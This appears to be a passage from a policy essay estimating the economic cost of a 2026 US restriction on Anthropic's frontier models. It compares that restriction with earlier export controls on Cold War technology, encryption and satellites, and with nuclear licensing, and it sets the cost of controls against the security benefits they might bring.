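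The slowest loss, and possibly the largest, would come from buyers who decide they can't rely on American models. The French telecoms company Orange told Reuters that Europe needs a service that will "never be switched off on a whim", according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Orange compared running a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, because no data goes back. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, exaggerated when he said the Americans had moved to closed models and "now there are only Chinese models in open source". Siemens told Reuters it used an open model from Nvidia as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

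Siemens and the others were using several suppliers before the June controls, so the letter can't have started that change, though it probably sped it up. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, who says most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of full independence. As recently as May, the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica had signed cloud deals with Google.

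European politicians reacted more strongly than European companies. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes leaders uniting behind calls for Europe to build its own frontier models. The researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about whether it could. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy instead. If Röttger is right, American companies will keep most of their European customers for some time, regardless of what those customers think of the US government.

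### Cold War export controls

The best-known estimate of what Cold War controls cost the United States is $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. It comes from *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a study by the consultant Finan for the National Academies' 1987 report. Finan set out to measure how much American companies lost because U.S. rules were stricter and slower than those of other CoCom countries. In theory, American firms would have lost very little business to competitors if every supplier had applied the same controls equally.

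Finan had good trade data for only one product, the instruments that laboratories use to analyse samples. The United States had loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the shared rules on these instruments, so he could compare exports before and after. He put the loss at 7 to 12 per cent of sales. He then applied a rate of 10 per cent to all individually licensed exports to CoCom countries, and raised or lowered it for other destinations. He assumed half the rate for companies with bulk licences, which cover many shipments, and a tenth of the rate for goods that needed no individual permission, because buyers tired of American red tape might still be put off.

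| Component | Estimated cost in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | $5.9 billion |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion |
| Companies' administrative costs | $0.5 billion |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 billion |
| Value of licences refused | $0.5 billion |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion |

Finan calculated the job losses by multiplying the $7.3 billion in lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars. He called the estimate conservative because it left out services, long-term damage to customer relationships, and small firms that gave up trying to export. But he added lost profits and lost research spending to the lost sales that would have paid for them, which seems to count some of the money twice. Most of the total also depends on applying a result for laboratory instruments to aircraft, computers and machine tools.

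The Pentagon rejected the report. Stephen Bryen, its head of trade security, said weaker controls would "hand the Soviets direct access to our technology", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Bryen's superior, Richard Perle, denounced both the report and its authors.

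The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets between $20 billion and $50 billion a year. Controls that prevented another loss of that size would have been worth even $9.3 billion, but the estimate covers only technology the Soviets obtained despite the controls. To answer Finan, the Pentagon would have had to estimate how much more they would have obtained if American rules had been no stricter than the allies'.

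Finan found that export controls cost American companies the most on goods of low or medium military importance, which made up an estimated 94 per cent of licensed trade by value. Foreign companies made good substitutes for these goods, so American exporters lost customers and the Soviets could often buy the same thing elsewhere. The most sensitive goods had few other sellers, and buyers put up with the paperwork, so controls on them cost the least and gave the most protection. Requiring licences for only the very best AI models would probably work the same way. Requiring them also for models that already had an equally good Chinese alternative would drive away customers and protect very little.

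Lost sales also overstate the cost to the country as a whole. In *Export Controls*, a study for Congress, Elwell (2000) explains that the workers and factories that would have made the lost exports make something else, less profitably, and domestic buyers may pay lower prices. From studies of other trade restrictions, he guessed that the economy loses between 5 and 35 per cent of the value of lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, that range gives a loss of roughly $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

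For 1995, Elwell started from an estimate of $10 billion to $40 billion in lost exports and calculated a national loss of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, most likely $2 billion to $4 billion. Even a $14 billion loss was only 0.2 per cent of GDP.

The fraction may be higher for AI. An engineering company that loses an order for a machine saves the steel and labour. An AI company that loses a foreign customer can sell the computing power it would have used to serve that customer, but it can't recover what it spent on training. Elwell also considers whether controls slow innovation for years afterwards. He thinks this would matter most for firms at the technological frontier, which need world markets to pay for their research. But he doubts that it changes a country's long-run growth, because American income per person had risen about 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years under very different trade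 policies.

In a later forecast covering AI and other emerging technologies, ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, estimated that new export controls could lower American firms' exports by $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years and cut 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. The range comes from assuming that controls would reduce exports by 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The study therefore shows how much trade was at stake, but not how much of it controls would actually eliminate.

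### Encryption

The encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer precedent, because the product was software. Companies could fairly easily get permission to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. For most stronger products they needed an individual licence, which officials often refused. An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the 128-bit keys available to American customers had 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities as the 40-bit keys sold abroad.

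Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to offer one version with strong encryption in the United States and another with weak encryption everywhere else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days using computers at work. This gave foreign customers good reason to question whether they should buy that version.

The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented large computer makers, warned that export controls on encryption could lead to up to $60 billion in lost sales and 200,000 lost jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council was far more cautious in 1996, when it suggested a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum for the affected market. The larger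 forecasts counted business that depended on encryption, such as online shopping and sales of whole computer systems, as well as encryption products.

Nobody found out who was right, because the Clinton administration largely gave up the controls in January 2000. It let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. By then, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Members of Congress were also pushing bills to relax the rules (Elwell lists two), and the government faced the court cases over whether code counts as speech.

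American software companies still dominated the market afterwards. Perhaps the administration relaxed the rules just in time, or perhaps the industry had exaggerated the danger. The weak keys, meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, were still making Americans less safe in 2015, fifteen years after officials abandoned the rule. Researchers discovered that year that many web servers still accepted the keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

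### Satellites

Congress made a longer-lasting mistake with satellites. In 1998, while a House committee was investigating whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's list of munitions. From March 1999, a manufacturer needed the same kind of licence for a television satellite as for a missile part, even for a sale to a NATO ally.

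American manufacturers then lost market share to European ones. Ryan Zelnio wrote in *The Space Review* in 2006 that the Americans' average share had fallen from 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent after it. European companies advertised satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets without US approval.

It is hard to say how much of the decline the controls caused, because the telecommunications slump after 2000 cut demand and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Customers ordered only about twenty large communications satellites in an ordinary year, so a single order could change a country's share by five percentage points. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey for the Air Force, space companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. Five years later, the Aerospace Industries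 Association, a trade body, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Both figures came from an industry that wanted the rules changed, yet the second annual figure is more than three times the first.

In January 2013, Congress gave the President back the power to take satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial communications satellites came off it in November 2014. The State and Defense Departments had by then concluded that the move wouldn't harm national security. Undoing a rule that Congress had passed in a few months took more than fifteen years, which gave European manufacturers plenty of time to find other suppliers and customers. A temporary AI control that officials fail to remove could have the same effect, and AI companies may be easier to replace than satellite makers, since customers can sometimes change models just by sending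 requests to a different server.

### What Anthropic lost in June 2026

If Anthropic had lost all of its revenue for the 18 days from 12 to 30 June, at the May run rate of $47 billion that Harris and Cho give, it would have lost

$47 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.3 billion.

Financial Express reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day, which also comes to roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days.

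The true loss was far smaller, because Anthropic left all its other models running. The May figure predates Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so nearly all the business behind the $47 billion could continue. Anthropic mostly lost the extra sales the new models would have brought in and the staff time it spent on negotiations and a new classifier. It may have saved some money, because the chips that would have run Fable 5 could serve customers of its older models.

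The company kept growing, though it might have grown faster without the controls. Weiss Ratings gives a run rate of more than $65 billion in July, a figure that Reuters had attributed to a single unnamed source. Quarterly revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, after rising about 145 per cent in the second. The blogger thezvi blames the slowdown on unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI, problems with how Fable handles customers' data, and perhaps the summer season. All of these seem more likely causes than 18 days without two models, though some customers may have left in June and not come back.

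The controls hurt some customers. Suddenly losing a main supplier could be serious for a small company such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the controls, even if the lost business barely affected the supplier. Such losses are too small to show up in national estimates.

A dispute with the government can even bring a company business. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Many people took the company's side in that dispute, which was about surveillance and weapons. The public might have less sympathy for a company that lost its models because they were too dangerous to sell.

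### What controls might save

Supporters of controls can reply that AI companies count only their own losses. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread through company networks and destroyed their data. It spread partly by using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion, several times the most that Anthropic could have lost in June.

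Suppose a control costs *C* and reduces the probability of an attack that would do damage *L* by *p*. The control pays for itself if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If an attack would do $10 billion of damage (*L*) and the control costs $2.3 billion (*C*), the control has to reduce the probability of the attack by 23 percentage points to justify its cost. If the real cost was nearer $200 million, two percentage points would be enough. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, a $200 million control would need to reduce its probability by only a fifth of a percentage point.

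This test requires supporters to show that the control makes an attack less likely, but not that an attack is likely. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, *p* was close to zero in June. A control on a model with a capability no other model had would be much more likely to justify its economic cost.

A rival that steals a model's weights can sell the same service more cheaply, so companies already have a reason to prevent theft. But they don't bear the damage to national security, so they will probably spend too little on prevention. Security rules for weights would cost money and slow some research, but they would be much cheaper than restrictions on sales because they wouldn't take any product away from customers.

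Controls can also help to sell a product. A hospital may be more willing to buy a model that an independent laboratory has tested, just as patients are more willing to take an approved medicine. But a power to withdraw a model overnight makes customers less sure of their supply. Orange complained that somebody could switch its supplier off without warning. A government that wanted to reassure customers about safety without making them doubt the supply would have to do most of its checking before the launch.

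Nuclear power grew quickly under licensing. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating in 1957. By 1990 the country had 112 reactors, which produced about a fifth of its electricity. That growth gives some support to the case in The National Interest for using the 1954 framework as a model for AI.

Licensing was only part of the reason the nuclear power industry grew. The government had also paid for the early research, leased utilities their fuel, and from 1957 capped their liability for accidents. The growth later stopped. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered no more for decades. This was partly because electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates were high, and partly because safety rules changed during construction and forced owners to rebuild parts of their reactors. The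 industry could cope with strict rules more easily than with unpredictable ones. AI companies faced similar unpredictability in 2026, when they had to deal with a framework they couldn't read and a licence requirement issued on a Friday evening.

### Selling AI abroad while restricting it

The Trump administration also wants foreigners to buy American AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of chips, cloud services, AI models, security and applications. Groups of companies would offer the packages to foreign buyers, and the government would help with loans and diplomacy. The order's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

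Eleven months later, the same department told Anthropic to stop supplying its best models to all foreigners. Governments considering an American package could see that Washington might withdraw a main part of it without notice. The European Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Chinese suppliers of open-weight models could point out that nobody else can switch off a model stored on a customer's own computer.

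The department could pursue both policies if it promoted most models and briefly restricted only the few with a dangerous ability that others lacked. Export contracts could also guarantee advance notice or continued access to an older model. Röttger's proposal that Europe tie access to data-centre investment is a similar idea from the buyer's side. But such guarantees would limit officials' freedom to act quickly, and Lutnick reserved as much of that freedom as possible in his June letters.

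American developers worry about losing customers to competitors with fewer rules. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter regulation in the West could let rivals in less regulated places develop and expand faster, and that Beijing might respond to American limits by restricting the use of American models. Any company facing regulation has a reason to warn about less regulated rivals. As Finan's study suggests, that warning is more convincing when the United States imposes controls alone than when other suppliers share them.

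### Delay and classification

A short licensing delay mostly postpones revenue, but AI models are replaced so quickly that even a fairly short delay can do real damage. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, almost a fifth of the time before GPT-6 Astra replaced it as the company's best model. Elwell reports that export licences in the 1990s took several weeks and often several months. At that speed, foreign customers would have received permission to buy GPT-5.6 about when it was replaced.

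Classification would cost far more than any of these precedents did, because it would stop ordinary sales at home as well as abroad. Export controls left American companies free to sell strong encryption and satellites to other Americans, and the government could lift the controls once they became pointless. A company could sell a classified model only to the government and a few cleared contractors, but it would still have to pay for the data centres it had ordered.

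If companies couldn't sell frontier models, somebody else would have to pay to develop them. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money. Four technology companies planned to spend more than twenty times that inflation-adjusted figure in 2026 alone, mostly because they expect to sell what the data centres produce. A government project wouldn't need all of that computing power, but taxpayers would have to replace whatever part of the investment depended on selling frontier models. If the government also wanted to own the companies, as Congress decided it should own fissionable material in 1946, it would have to compensate shareholders for businesses that investors value at around a trillion dollars each.

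The government could instead classify a training method but let the company keep selling models made with it. This would cost much less, and most of the expense would come from clearances, secure rooms and slower research. But it would provide less protection, because rivals could still distil those models.
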